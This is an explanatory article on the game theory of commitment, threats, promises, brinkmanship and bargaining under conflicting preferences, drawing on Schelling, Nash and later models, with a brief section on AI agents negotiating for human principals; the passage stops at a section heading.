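# Commitment, threats and signalling between agents with conflicting preferences

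## The basic concepts: conflict with a shared interest in agreement

In a mixed-motive game, the players all want to avoid some outcomes but rank the others differently. A union and an employer both lose from a long strike, but the union wants a high wage and the employer a low one. A buyer and a seller may both gain from the sale of a house, but each extra dollar on the price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. The terms used to describe such situations come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its work on threats and commitments owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling.

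Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, placed the mixed-motive game between two limiting cases, pure conflict and pure coordination, and illustrated all three with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty. The two men are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. In pure conflict, Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one, so one man's gain is the other's loss. In pure coordination, both win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is, and their only difficulty is to guess alike. In the mixed-motive game, they also win only if they get off at the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty gains more at another.

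Schelling thought pure conflict was rare. Outside a war of extermination, he argued, even enemies would both rather avoid certain outcomes, so "winning" means doing well by one's own values rather than doing better than the adversary. A successful strike by employees, for example, may be one that never takes place. In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, who told him that the book had changed his thinking on this point. Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had assumed that one could always separate them.

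### A game of Chicken

Two drivers, named Row and Column after their places in the table below, head towards each other on a narrow road. Each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. A payoff is a number showing how much a player values an outcome on that player's own scale, so Row's 5 and Column's 5 need not mean equal satisfaction.

| | Column dares | Column swerves |
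|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. Any move away from the crash is a Pareto improvement, since even a driver who swerves alone gets 1 instead of −9. The other three outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Moving from (3, 3) to (5, 1), for example, lowers Column's payoff from 3 to 1. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that falls short of this frontier. By this definition, no conflict has occurred if Column gives way to a bully and gets 1, because (5, 1) is on the frontier.

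Chicken is also a crude model of bargaining. Daring means insisting on one's own terms, and swerving means accepting the other side's. If both insist, there is no deal, and the payoffs they get without one are called the disagreement point, here (−9, −9). Disagreement is not always this bad. When a house sale falls through, the seller still has the house and the buyer still has the money. In a strike or a price war, however, both sides end up worse off than when they started.

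The standard tool for working out what the drivers should do is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Myerson (2009) gives the usual justification in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*: if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to act differently, which would make the prediction false.

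Chicken has three equilibria. If Column is going to swerve, Row does best to dare (5 beats 3), and if Row is going to dare, Column does best to swerve (1 beats −9). So "Row dares, Column swerves" is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is its mirror image. In the third, both players randomise. Suppose Column dares with probability *p*. Row's expected payoffs are then:

- from daring, −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*
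- from swerving, 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 1/6, so Row is then indifferent and has no reason not to randomise too. The game is symmetric, so Column is indifferent when Row also dares with probability 1/6. Each then expects a payoff of 3 − 2/6, or about 2.67. On average, out of 36 plays, both swerve in 25, only one swerves in 10, and they crash in 1.

Both drivers would do better if they both swerved every time and got 3 each. But that is not an equilibrium, because a driver who is sure the other will swerve would rather dare.

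### Why rational players can still crash

Myerson's justification rules out predictions that are not equilibria, but it does not help anybody choose among the three equilibria that remain. Each player prefers the one in which only the other swerves. In its research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation points out that the players can therefore crash in two ways. They may randomise and both happen to dare, or each may play its part in the equilibrium it prefers, in which case both dare and the crash is certain. Neither requires a player to misread the payoffs or to want the other hurt.

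Schelling described the same problem in ordinary haggling. Any price between the lowest a seller will take and the highest a buyer will pay is better for both than no sale. At any such price, at least one of them would concede a little more to save the deal, and the other knows it, so "there is no resting place," as Schelling wrote. Each concedes only if he thinks the other will not, and that belief depends on what he thinks the other believes about him.

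In the mixed equilibrium, a worse disagreement point makes disagreement rarer. How often players crash depends on how much they lose in a crash compared with the prize for standing firm. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, analyses an international crisis with the same structure. The payoffs are −5 each if both sides escalate, 1 and −1 if only one does, and 0 each if neither does. Each side escalates with probability 1/5, so both escalate 4% of the time. In Myerson's version, two people stand near an asset worth *V*, and each can claim it or defer. If both claim it, they fight and each loses *c*. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). With his numbers, 99 for the asset and 1 for the fight, they fight about 98% of the time and expect to gain nothing on average. In the drivers' game, if the crash payoff changes from −9 to −99,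 each driver dares only once in 51 plays, and they collide about once in 2,600.

These figures may not be reliable forecasts. Slantchev takes the mixed equilibrium as the reasonable prediction for a real crisis. That has some merit, because in the other two equilibria everybody knows in advance who will back down, so there is hardly a crisis. But in the mixed equilibrium, Row's probability of daring is whatever makes Column indifferent, so it depends on Column's payoffs and not on Row's own. Few frightened drivers seem likely to choose their odds by working out the other driver's payoffs.

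Something outside the payoffs often determines which equilibrium the players reach. Schelling called this a focal point, meaning any feature of the setting or the players' shared history that leads both to expect the same equilibrium. In Myerson's property game, the focal point is ownership. If both people regard the asset as belonging to the first, the first claims it and the second defers, because a claim by the second would only start a fight. The convention can hold even if neither cares about justice. When there is no convention, or when each side can cite a different one, a player may try to set the other's expectations through its own actions.

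### Commitments, threats, warnings and promises

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options, so that one will act as announced. If Row could make swerving impossible, and Column saw it, Column would face a choice between −9 and 1 and would swerve. Schelling observed that this amounts to moving first. (It goes badly, of course, if both drivers do it.)

In Schelling's account, someone who makes a threat declares that, if the other side does a certain thing, he will respond in a way that he would plainly prefer not to when the time came. He is committing to a reaction, rather than to a fixed action as in an ordinary commitment. Everyday usage of "threat" is broader, and Schelling proposed the word "warning" for the cases his definition excludes. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to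 call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A threat has to work even though the landowner will want to back out, whereas a warning only has to inform the trespasser.

Schelling found promises harder to define, because the other side does not always welcome them. A government that wants spies to give themselves up, for example, must promise immunity to those who come forward as well as threaten relentless pursuit. The spies might have preferred a government that could not make that promise, since the threat would then have been useless. He suggested that a promise might be better defined as a commitment that the other side can enforce or release as it chooses, but in the end he treated threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, that of binding oneself selectively and conditionally. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a threat declares an intention to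 harm the other side if it does not comply, and a promise declares an intention to benefit it if it does. Slantchev adds that a threat is a burden to the side that made it when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds.

### Credibility

A threat or promise is credible if the other side has reason to expect that its maker will carry it out. The way to check is by backward induction, which means working out what the player who makes the last decision would want to do at that moment, and then stepping back to the decision before.

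Suppose the drivers move in turn, with Column first, and Row sees Column's move before choosing. Before they start, Row announces: "If you dare, I will dare as well. If you swerve, so will I." The first sentence is a threat and the second a promise. If Column believed both, it would swerve, because 3 is better than −9. But once Column has dared, Row gets −9 by carrying out the threat and 1 by swerving, so it swerves. If Column has swerved, Row gets 3 by keeping the promise and 5 by daring, so it dares. Column can work this out beforehand. It will get 5 by daring and 1 by swerving, so it dares despite Row's announcement.

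The Nash test alone does not rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out. If Row plans to dare whatever happens and Column, expecting this, swerves, neither can gain by changing its plan. The pair of plans is therefore an equilibrium, but only because Column never tests the threat. When moves come in sequence, game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the plans to remain best responses from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten introduced this refinement in the 1960s, and Myerson traces Selten's interest in the problem partly to Schelling's book.

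Backward induction also shows when a statement alone is enough to deter an opponent. Slantchev applies it to a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States blockades Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. He assumes that the Americans would rather fight than let a Soviet ship through, so the Soviets do better to stay away. By Schelling's definitions, the American position in this model is a warning, and its credibility comes entirely from the assumed payoffs.

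Schelling argued that a threat can be plausible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener at least as much as the target, which some theorists of the 1950s had denied. Column's decision to give in depends on whether it expects Row to carry out the threat and on what Column would then lose. Row's losses matter only because they give Row a reason to back out, and a sufficiently firm commitment removes that reason.

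### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence aims to stop the other side from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling coined "compellence" for making the other side act or stop what it is already doing. He explained the difference with cars. If I park across your path, I deter you, because I can sit there and leave the decision to collide to you. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop, while I still have time to get out of the way.

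Deterrent and compellent threats differ in timing and clarity. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deterrent demand "stop where you are" is clear, whereas the compellent demand "go back" leaves open how far. Any threat also needs an assurance that compliance will prevent the punishment, because "one more step and I shoot" gives the target no reason to stop if it expects to be shot anyway. With deterrence, each day that the target complies and goes unpunished makes this assurance more credible. With compellence, the target has to believe that giving in once will not bring a second demand, as when someone decides whether to pay a blackmailer.

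Deterrence can also be eroded by small steps, none of which seems worth punishing. In Schelling's example, a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. Slantchev judges that threats generally suit deterrence and promises suit compellence. A reward for not attacking must continue indefinitely and may strengthen the recipient, while a reward for dismantling a weapons programme gives the other side a reason to provide evidence that it has done so.

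### Bargaining for a principal

In all these games a player may be acting for somebody else. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, and an AI agent bargains for a principal when it makes offers and accepts or refuses terms in that principal's interests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that already do this, including one that disputes bills by telephone, and argues that the habit of helping whoever is on the line is exactly the wrong one for such work. *Loyal Agents* (2026) treats loyalty as largely a matter of what an agent discloses, since the other side may use a disclosure against the principal. But principals with loyal agents can still want different things. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each, built on its Claude models, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings with no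 human approval along the way. In the run whose trades the employees honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran trial markets that mixed a stronger and a weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when the weaker one did. This was a friendly market among colleagues, with little occasion for threats. Even so, the $27 difference was a gain to one principal and a loss to the other, so a loyal agent for the seller had to aim for a higher price and a loyal agent for the buyer for a lower one.

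## How one side can gain by binding itself

An extra option rarely harms a person deciding alone, because he can ignore it, though a dieter may find that hard. In a mixed-motive game an extra option can do harm, because the other side knows about it. If a seller is free to accept a lower price, the buyer has a reason to hold out for one. Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

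Suppose Row throws its steering wheel out of the window while Column is watching and can still swerve. Column then swerves, and Row gets 5, instead of 3 from mutual swerving or an expected payoff of about 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium. Compared with mutual swerving, the commitment moves 2 units from Column to Row and leaves their combined payoff at 6. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, it raises the combined payoff from about 5.33 to 6 by removing the chance of a crash. Column is worse off in both comparisons.

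Schelling gave the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay only $16,000. The buyer could say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes $16,000 his actual limit by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and he accepts unless he is angry enough to refuse.

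Having fewer options can also protect the target of a threat. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver cannot open the lock, so a robber can see that threatening the driver would gain nothing.

Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which deals with accidents that one party could still have prevented when the other no longer could. A commitment leaves that last chance with the other side, so it works only if the other side learns of it in time and still has a tolerable way to give in.

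### Ways of committing, and how they fail

The simplest method is to destroy the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. Schelling cites a newspaper report from May 1957 about striking Japanese railway workers, who sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and halted 192 trains. Strikers sitting on the rails cannot get away quickly, so the engine driver has to stop. But the driver can set the throttle to a slow speed, climb down in full view, walk through the station and get back on when the engine catches up with him. The strikers then have to move. They can prevent this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, provided the driver knows they have done so before he climbs down.

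Binding oneself to a demand fails if the other side binds itself first or does not learn of the commitment in time. It also fails if the demand is more than the other side can concede. Both sides may then want to undo the commitment, but they will disagree about how, since each way of undoing it leads to different terms.

A bargainer can also stake a reputation, so that conceding now would lose more in later negotiations than it gains in this one. A union that deals with many plants can say that it will have to give all of them whatever it concedes to one, but an employer with one plant and one union cannot make that argument. Union leaders may also stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their posts if they demanded $2 and settled for $1.60. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether people use such a tactic deliberately. His examples show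 that the tactic is possible, but not how common it is.

Staking its reputation on a demand binds a union only if an audience knows both the demand and the final settlement. An employer can therefore weaken the commitment by insisting on secret talks, or by offering fringe benefits that nobody can compare with the original wage demand. The benefits give the union's leaders an excuse to settle, and if the employer can see that excuse from the start, the commitment is not very strong to begin with. A union can defend a principle more easily than a number. Few people would believe that it would strike over the difference between $2.07 and $2.02, but they might believe it would strike if it had pledged itself to cost-of-living increases.

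A contract can attach a penalty to backing down, but the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose Row must pay a fine if it swerves. If Column dares, Row gets −9 by daring and 1 minus the fine by swerving, so Row will dare only if the fine is above 10. If the fine is 5, Column dares, Row swerves, and Row gets −4 instead of the 1 it would have got without the fine.

Even a large fine may fail to bind Row if Row can reach the person who would collect it. The collector gets nothing if the drivers crash, so once Column has dared, the collector does better to accept a small payment and release Row. Column can foresee this. In the house example, the seller himself could offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to let the buyer off. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagined institutions whose business would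 depend on never renegotiating such contracts.

### Giving the decision to an agent

A principal can commit itself by giving an agent instructions that nobody can change in time. A board of directors might authorise its agent to pay up to $16,000 for a property and then be unable to meet again for several months. The principal can also choose an agent with different interests. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Schelling also gives the example of using thugs and sadists to guard prisoners or collect extortion money.

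In the version of the drivers' game where Column moves first, Row's threat to dare is not credible, and Row ends up with 1. Row can do better by handing the wheel to such an agent and paying it 2 units if it dares and nothing if it swerves. The agent bears none of the damage from a crash, so it will dare whatever Column does, even though Row would want it to swerve if Column dared. Column knows the contract and swerves. Row gets 5, or 3 after paying the agent. In a numerical example of Schelling's with different payoffs, the principal also happens to get 1 without the agent and 3 with it.

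In 1991, the economists Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai analysed delegation under contracts that the other side can observe, and Michael Katz analysed delegation under contracts that it cannot observe. The drivers' game shows why this difference matters.

If Column cannot see the agent's contract, it can respond only to its own guess about the contract. If Column guesses that the agent is soft, it dares, and Row is then better off with a soft agent. If Column guesses that the agent is tough, it swerves, and Row is then happy with a tough one. Either guess can be self-fulfilling, so the agent has not solved the problem of several equilibria that it was meant to solve. Row can announce that its agent has orders to dare, but it would say the same if the agent had orders to swerve.

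A contract that Column can see but Row can revise is also a weak commitment. Suppose Column dares and Row can still telephone the agent. If the agent dares, Row gets −11, counting the fee. If Row offers the agent 3 units to swerve instead, the agent earns more and Row gets −2. Row and the agent both want to change the contract, and Column dares because it expects them to. Schelling's examples therefore tend to keep the principal out of reach, as when a messenger carries a final offer with a deadline and is too far from home to ask for new orders.

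Delegation can also weaken a bargainer. An employee whose pay depends more on whether there is a deal than on its terms has a reason to concede early.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat to crash is hard to believe while Row can still swerve. Saying that it *may* crash does not help, because Row then admits that it will have a choice, and Column knows that Row would swerve. Schelling's solution was for the threatener to start something that it cannot fully control. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both, the other will not believe him. But if he starts to rock the boat, it may tip over without anybody deciding that it should. This tactic is usually called brinkmanship.

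Schelling thought that crises between nuclear powers worked partly in this way. A small war makes a general war more likely, through false alarms, panic or misread intentions, so a government can credibly threaten a small war even if nobody believes it would choose a general one. He described the American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each of which added to the chance of general war if the Soviet Union crossed it. The common image was of a single wire that would certainly start one.

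In the drivers' game, suppose Row demands the road. If Column complies, Row gets 5 and Column gets 1. If Column refuses, a process outside Row's control causes a crash with probability *q*, and otherwise Row swerves. Column's expected payoffs are:

- from refusing, −9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 14*q*
- from complying, 1

Column does better to comply once *q* exceeds 4/14, or 2/7. Compared with complying, Column gains 4 units by defying an empty threat and loses 10 in a crash, and the 14 is the sum of the two. Raising the risk much above 2/7 brings no extra compliance from a Column with these payoffs.

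But Column may refuse all the same. Row may have misjudged Column's payoffs, the message may not have arrived, or Column may already have committed itself. Let *r* be the chance that Column refuses for some such reason. When it does, Row's expected payoff is −9*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 − 10*q*. Before it knows the answer, Row therefore expects:

5(1 − *r*) + (1 − 10*q*)*r* = 5 − (4 + 10*q*)*r*

This is more than the 3 from mutual swerving only if *r* is below 1/(2 + 5*q*). The threat is therefore worth making if the chance of refusal is below about 29% when *q* = 0.3, or below about 14% when *q* = 1. The smaller threat is just as persuasive to a Column that understands it, and Row loses much less if Column refuses anyway.

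Schelling's own calculation assumes that a threatener who makes no threat has to give way, which would leave Row with 1 rather than 3. The threat is then worth making at *q* = 0.3 if the chance of refusal is below 57%, and at *q* = 1 if it is below 29%. So a driver who expects to back down has much more reason to gamble than one who can have a fair compromise.

The calculation assumes that *r* does not depend on *q*. Schelling called this a somewhat special assumption and illustrated it with burglars. It holds if the threat deters all the burglars who steal for money, and no available threat deters those who steal for fun. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how much risk they will accept, a higher chance of conviction deters more of them. Row would then have a reason to set *q* above 2/7.

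The threatener may also have to run the risk before the target can comply. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a motorist, who accelerates to a dangerous speed and tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window. They could crash before the hitchhiker decides. In the drivers' game, if the chance of such an early crash were above 1/7, Row would do worse than if both drivers swerved, even if Column never refused.

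An ordinary threat loses credibility when the target defies it and nothing happens. A threat of risk need not, because surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that had known odds of starting a war each day and that its owner could not switch off. In a real crisis, nobody can set *q* at 0.3. The odds are a matter of judgement, and the threatener can often stop. The target may therefore hold out and look for signs that the other side is losing its nerve.

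### Why promises need commitment too

The commitments described so far mostly help one side at the other's expense, but a binding promise can help both. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. This right helps a company borrow, because few people would lend money to one they could not take to court.

In Myerson's example of a prisoner's dilemma, two friendly players get 30 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, it gets 50 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual friendliness to mutual aggression.

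Suppose the players move in turn. The second mover will be aggressive because that gets it 50 instead of 30 if the first mover was friendly, and 20 instead of 0 if the first mover was aggressive. The first mover expects this and is aggressive too, so both get 20. If the second mover binds itself to copy the first, the first mover can get 30 by being friendly or 20 by being aggressive. It chooses to be friendly, and both get 30. The second mover gains 10 by giving up the chance to take 50. An unconditional promise to be friendly would not work, because the first mover would then be aggressive and take the 50. If they had to move at the same time, both would need to make binding promises.

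Sometimes both sides want a promise that neither can make binding. A kidnapper may wish to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to identify him, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Rulers exchanged hostages for the same purpose.

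People who will deal with each other again can sometimes do without binding themselves. If two people play the prisoner's dilemma twice, a promise to reward first-round friendliness in the second round is worthless, because both will be aggressive in the second round whatever happened in the first. Myerson replaces the second round with a game that has a good equilibrium, worth 50 to each player, and a bad one, worth 20 to each. The players can expect to reach the good one only if both were friendly in the first round. A player who is aggressive in the first round then gains 20 in that round but loses 30 in the second. The promise and the threat are both credible, because neither player would want to depart from either equilibrium if they expected the other to keep to it.

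Another method is to divide the exchange into small steps. Schelling imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. If each fears that the other will cheat, they can take turns giving small amounts, so neither ever risks more than one contribution.

A promise also has to concern something the other side can observe. Someone who buys votes in a secret ballot cannot check how each person voted, so he may have to make payment depend on his candidate winning. The voter's inability to make a convincing promise keeps him from selling his vote, but it also protects him, because nobody can usefully threaten him into voting a certain way.

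### How binding threats can divide a surplus

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), John Nash extended his earlier theory of bargaining to include threats, combining them with enforceable agreements in one model. As Kohlberg and Neyman describe the model in *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), each player first declares what it will do if talks fail, and these threats bind both players. They then agree on the best joint outcome and share the gain from agreement according to principles of fairness.

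The solution is simplest when payoffs are transferable, which means that one player can pay the other and each unit that one gives up is a unit that the other receives. Let *s* be the largest total the players can reach together, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what they get if both carry out their threats. Each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. For the first player this is:

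*d*₁ + (*s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *s*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

The second player gets *s*/2 − (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so only the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂ matters when the players choose their threats. The first player wants this difference to be as large as possible, and the second wants it to be as small as possible. This is a game of pure conflict, and its value is the difference that results when both choose their best threats. The first player ends up with half the largest total plus half that value, and the second with half the total minus half that value.

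Suppose two firms can each harm the other at some cost to themselves:

| | Second does not harm | Second harms |
|---|---|---|
| **First does not harm** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **First harms** | 2, −4 | −1, −5 |

The largest total is 8. If neither firm could make threats, each would keep its 4. The differences in payoff, first firm minus second, are:

| | Second does not harm | Second harms |
|---|---|---|
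| **First does not harm** | 0 | −1 |
| **First harms** | 6 | 4 |

Each firm threatens to harm the other, because doing so shifts the difference between their payoffs in its own favour whatever the other does. If both carried out their threats, the first firm's payoff would exceed the second's by 4, so the firms receive 8/2 + 4/2 = 6 and 8/2 − 4/2 = 2. In practice, neither harms the other and the second pays the first 2 units. Without the second firm's threat, the difference would have been 6 and the split 7 to 1, so the threat gains it 1 unit.

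The threat works only if the first firm can bind itself to carry it out. Each firm does better by not harming the other, whatever the other does. If the talks failed and both were free to choose, neither would do any damage and each would get 4, so the second firm would have no reason to pay.

An advantage in threats can be hard to spot. Kohlberg and Neyman give a game in which the set of possible payoffs is symmetrical, each player can guarantee itself exactly 0, and the largest total is 3. Despite this symmetry, one player gets 2 of the 3 units because it has a move that leaves it 1 unit ahead of the other whatever the other does. They also extended the formula to many players. If a large number of people can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth about 25% of their output. If wrongly refusing approval would expose the regulator to an expected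 punishment equal to half the lost output, its share falls to about 6%, even though it never refuses.

The formula has theoretical support. Nash (1950), in an earlier paper also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that all the major solutions for two players with variable threats coincide when payoffs are transferable and both players know the whole game. Enforcing threats remains a weak point, but Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that it is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. These results don't show that people bargain this way, and Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) acknowledge that economists have rarely applied the more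 general version of the solution.

The formula also assumes a particular kind of commitment. Schelling pointed out that Nash's players threaten harm unless they reach *some* agreement, whereas the players in his own analysis insist on a specific one. If the first firm could bind itself to harm the second unless it got what it demanded, the second could get no more than −4 by refusing and would accept anything better, so the first could claim almost 12. If the second firm bound itself first, the first could get no more than 1 by refusing, so the second could claim almost 7. Together, the two claims far exceed the 8 units available.

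## What happens when both sides can bind themselves

Throwing out its steering wheel gets Row 5 if Column can still swerve, but −9 if Column has just thrown out its own. Schelling shows how this could happen with an example of two people who bargain by post. A final demand binds its writer as soon as he signs the letter, but the other person does not know about it until it arrives. If both sign on the same day, they commit to incompatible demands and there is no sale. Neither has made an obvious mistake, since either would have won if the other had been slower.

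### Attempts to commit that may fail

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models this problem formally. Two bargainers make demands at the same time, before either knows what penalty he would bear for backing down. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each learns his own penalty but not the other's, and both then decide at the same time whether to back down. If neither does, there is no deal.

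Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed that when bargainers are unlikely to lose much by backing down, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

A simpler version makes the reason easier to see. In their survey *Causes of War* (2024), Baliga and Sjöström combine Crawford's model with one that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published in 2008. They make these assumptions:

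- Each side decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand.
- An attempt costs something, and it succeeds with probability *q*, which is above 0 and below 1. One side's success does not affect the other's.
- Neither side has private information.
- If both attempts succeed, neither side can retreat from its demand. The demands are incompatible, so there is a conflict.
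- If only one attempt succeeds, the other side can accept the demand or fight.
- If neither succeeds, the existing division stays in place.

Ellingsen and Miettinen found that if trying to commit reduces a side's payoff by a small enough amount, both sides try, and each demands the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. Conflict occurs when both attempts succeed, which has probability *q*².

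Suppose two sides have 100 units to divide. Each gets 50 if neither commits, and nothing if they fight. A side that alone succeeds in committing can take practically everything. Let *q*, the probability that an attempt to commit succeeds, be 1/2. An attempt then raises a side's expected payoff from 50 to 75 if the other side makes no attempt, and from 25 to 37.5 if it does. As long as an attempt costs less than 12.5, each side does better by trying, whatever the other does. Both therefore try, they fight a quarter of the time, and each expects 37.5 minus the cost of the attempt. Each would have got 50 if neither had tried, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

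A lower *q* makes conflict rarer but still leaves each side a reason to try to bind itself. If *q* is 1/10, both attempts succeed only 1% of the time, but a side still gains 4.5 units by trying against an opponent who also tries. The gain shrinks roughly in proportion to *q*, while the chance that both succeed shrinks with the square of *q*. Crawford's result rests on the same idea, that a side has little to fear from making a large demand when the other side will probably be able to back down.

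If commitments never fail, a side gains nothing by trying to commit against an opponent who is sure to commit. The game then has the same three kinds of equilibrium as Chicken. In two of them, one side commits and takes everything. In the third, both randomise, and if an attempt costs 1 unit, each side tries 98% of the time and they fight about 96% of the time. So a small chance of failure removes the equilibria in which one side doesn't try to commit.

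In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, a worse crash made crashes rarer. Baliga and Sjöström find the reverse when each side privately knows how much it would lose by attempting to commit. A worse war lets a committed country demand more, so countries attempt commitment more often. Suppose two countries hold 50 units of territory each and are equally likely to win a war, *q* is 1/2, and the loss from an attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25 units. If each country would lose the equivalent of 20 units by fighting, whoever wins, an uncommitted country will accept as little as 30 units to avoid war, and a committed country can demand 70. By their formula, each country then attempts to commit a third of the time, and war occurs in 2.8% of cases. If the loss from fighting is 40 units, a committed country can demand 90. Each country then attempts to commit 57% of the time, and the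 chance of war rises to 8.2%.

Both countries could avoid the risk by agreeing beforehand not to attempt commitments. Baliga and Sjöström rule this out because, like Schelling, they regard such tactics as part of bargaining. Their assumption is reasonable for rivals who cannot police each other, but a union and an employer who negotiate every year might be able to keep such an agreement.

### Holding out in the hope that the other side concedes

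In these models, a commitment either lasts permanently or fails immediately. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) instead let commitments wear off at random times, after which a negotiator can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and agree when one side's commitment wears off. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

A bargainer who isn't committed can also hold out, hoping the other side will think he is. Abreu and Gul (2000) built a theory on this in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Each side has some probability of being a committed type, a bargainer who never retreats from a fixed demand. A side that isn't committed can concede at any time, but it can imitate the committed type until it does.

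Let the total be 1. The first side demands *a* and the second demands *b*, with *a* + *b* greater than 1. The second side gets 1 − *a* if it concedes now and *b* if the first side concedes. Both prefer an early agreement to a late one, and the discount rate *r* measures how quickly a delayed payoff loses value for the second side.

Suppose the second side considers waiting a little longer, for a short time *dt*. Let λ be the rate at which the first side concedes, so that the chance of a concession in that time is λ*dt*. The second side then compares:

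- the cost of waiting, which is the interest on the share it could already have: *r*(1 − *a*)*dt*
- the expected gain, which is the chance of a concession times the improvement it would bring: λ*dt* × (*b* − (1 − *a*)) = λ(*a* + *b* − 1)*dt*

If the cost were higher, the second side would concede straight away. If the gain were higher, it would not concede yet, and the first side would have no reason to wait for it. In equilibrium the two are therefore equal, which gives the first side's concession rate:

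λ = *r*(1 − *a*)/(*a* + *b* − 1)

The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives the second side's rate. The *r* in the formula is the opponent's, so a side concedes faster when its opponent is impatient. An impatient opponent will keep waiting only if a concession is more likely to come soon.

Each side becomes more convinced that the other is committed as time passes without a concession. If a side is committed with initial probability *z* and does not concede at the start, the other side becomes certain of its commitment at time −ln(*z*)/λ. By then, any bargainer who was only imitating the committed type has given up. Both sides must become certain at the same time. If one became certain first, it would concede at once, and the other would have waited for that concession instead of giving up just before it.

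Suppose that both sides demand 60%, both have a discount rate of 0.1, and each has a 5% chance of being committed. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2. The longest possible delay before somebody concedes is −ln(0.05)/0.2, or about 15 periods. Most disputes end much sooner, and half end within about 1.7 periods. The two sides fail to agree only if both are committed, which happens in one case in 400.

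A bargainer who is free to concede could do so at the start and get 0.4. He is indifferent between this and waiting, so his expected payoff is 0.4 however long he holds out. The two sides together expect about 0.8, so delay destroys about a fifth of the surplus. A committed bargainer expects slightly less than 0.4, because he goes on waiting even when the other side is certain never to concede.

The 5% share of committed types has almost no effect on this loss. If committed types were one in a million, the longest delay would be about 69 periods, but the concession rate would still be 0.2 and each side would still expect a payoff of 0.4. Imitating a committed type can therefore cause considerable delay even when such types are extremely rare.

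### When it pays to demand less

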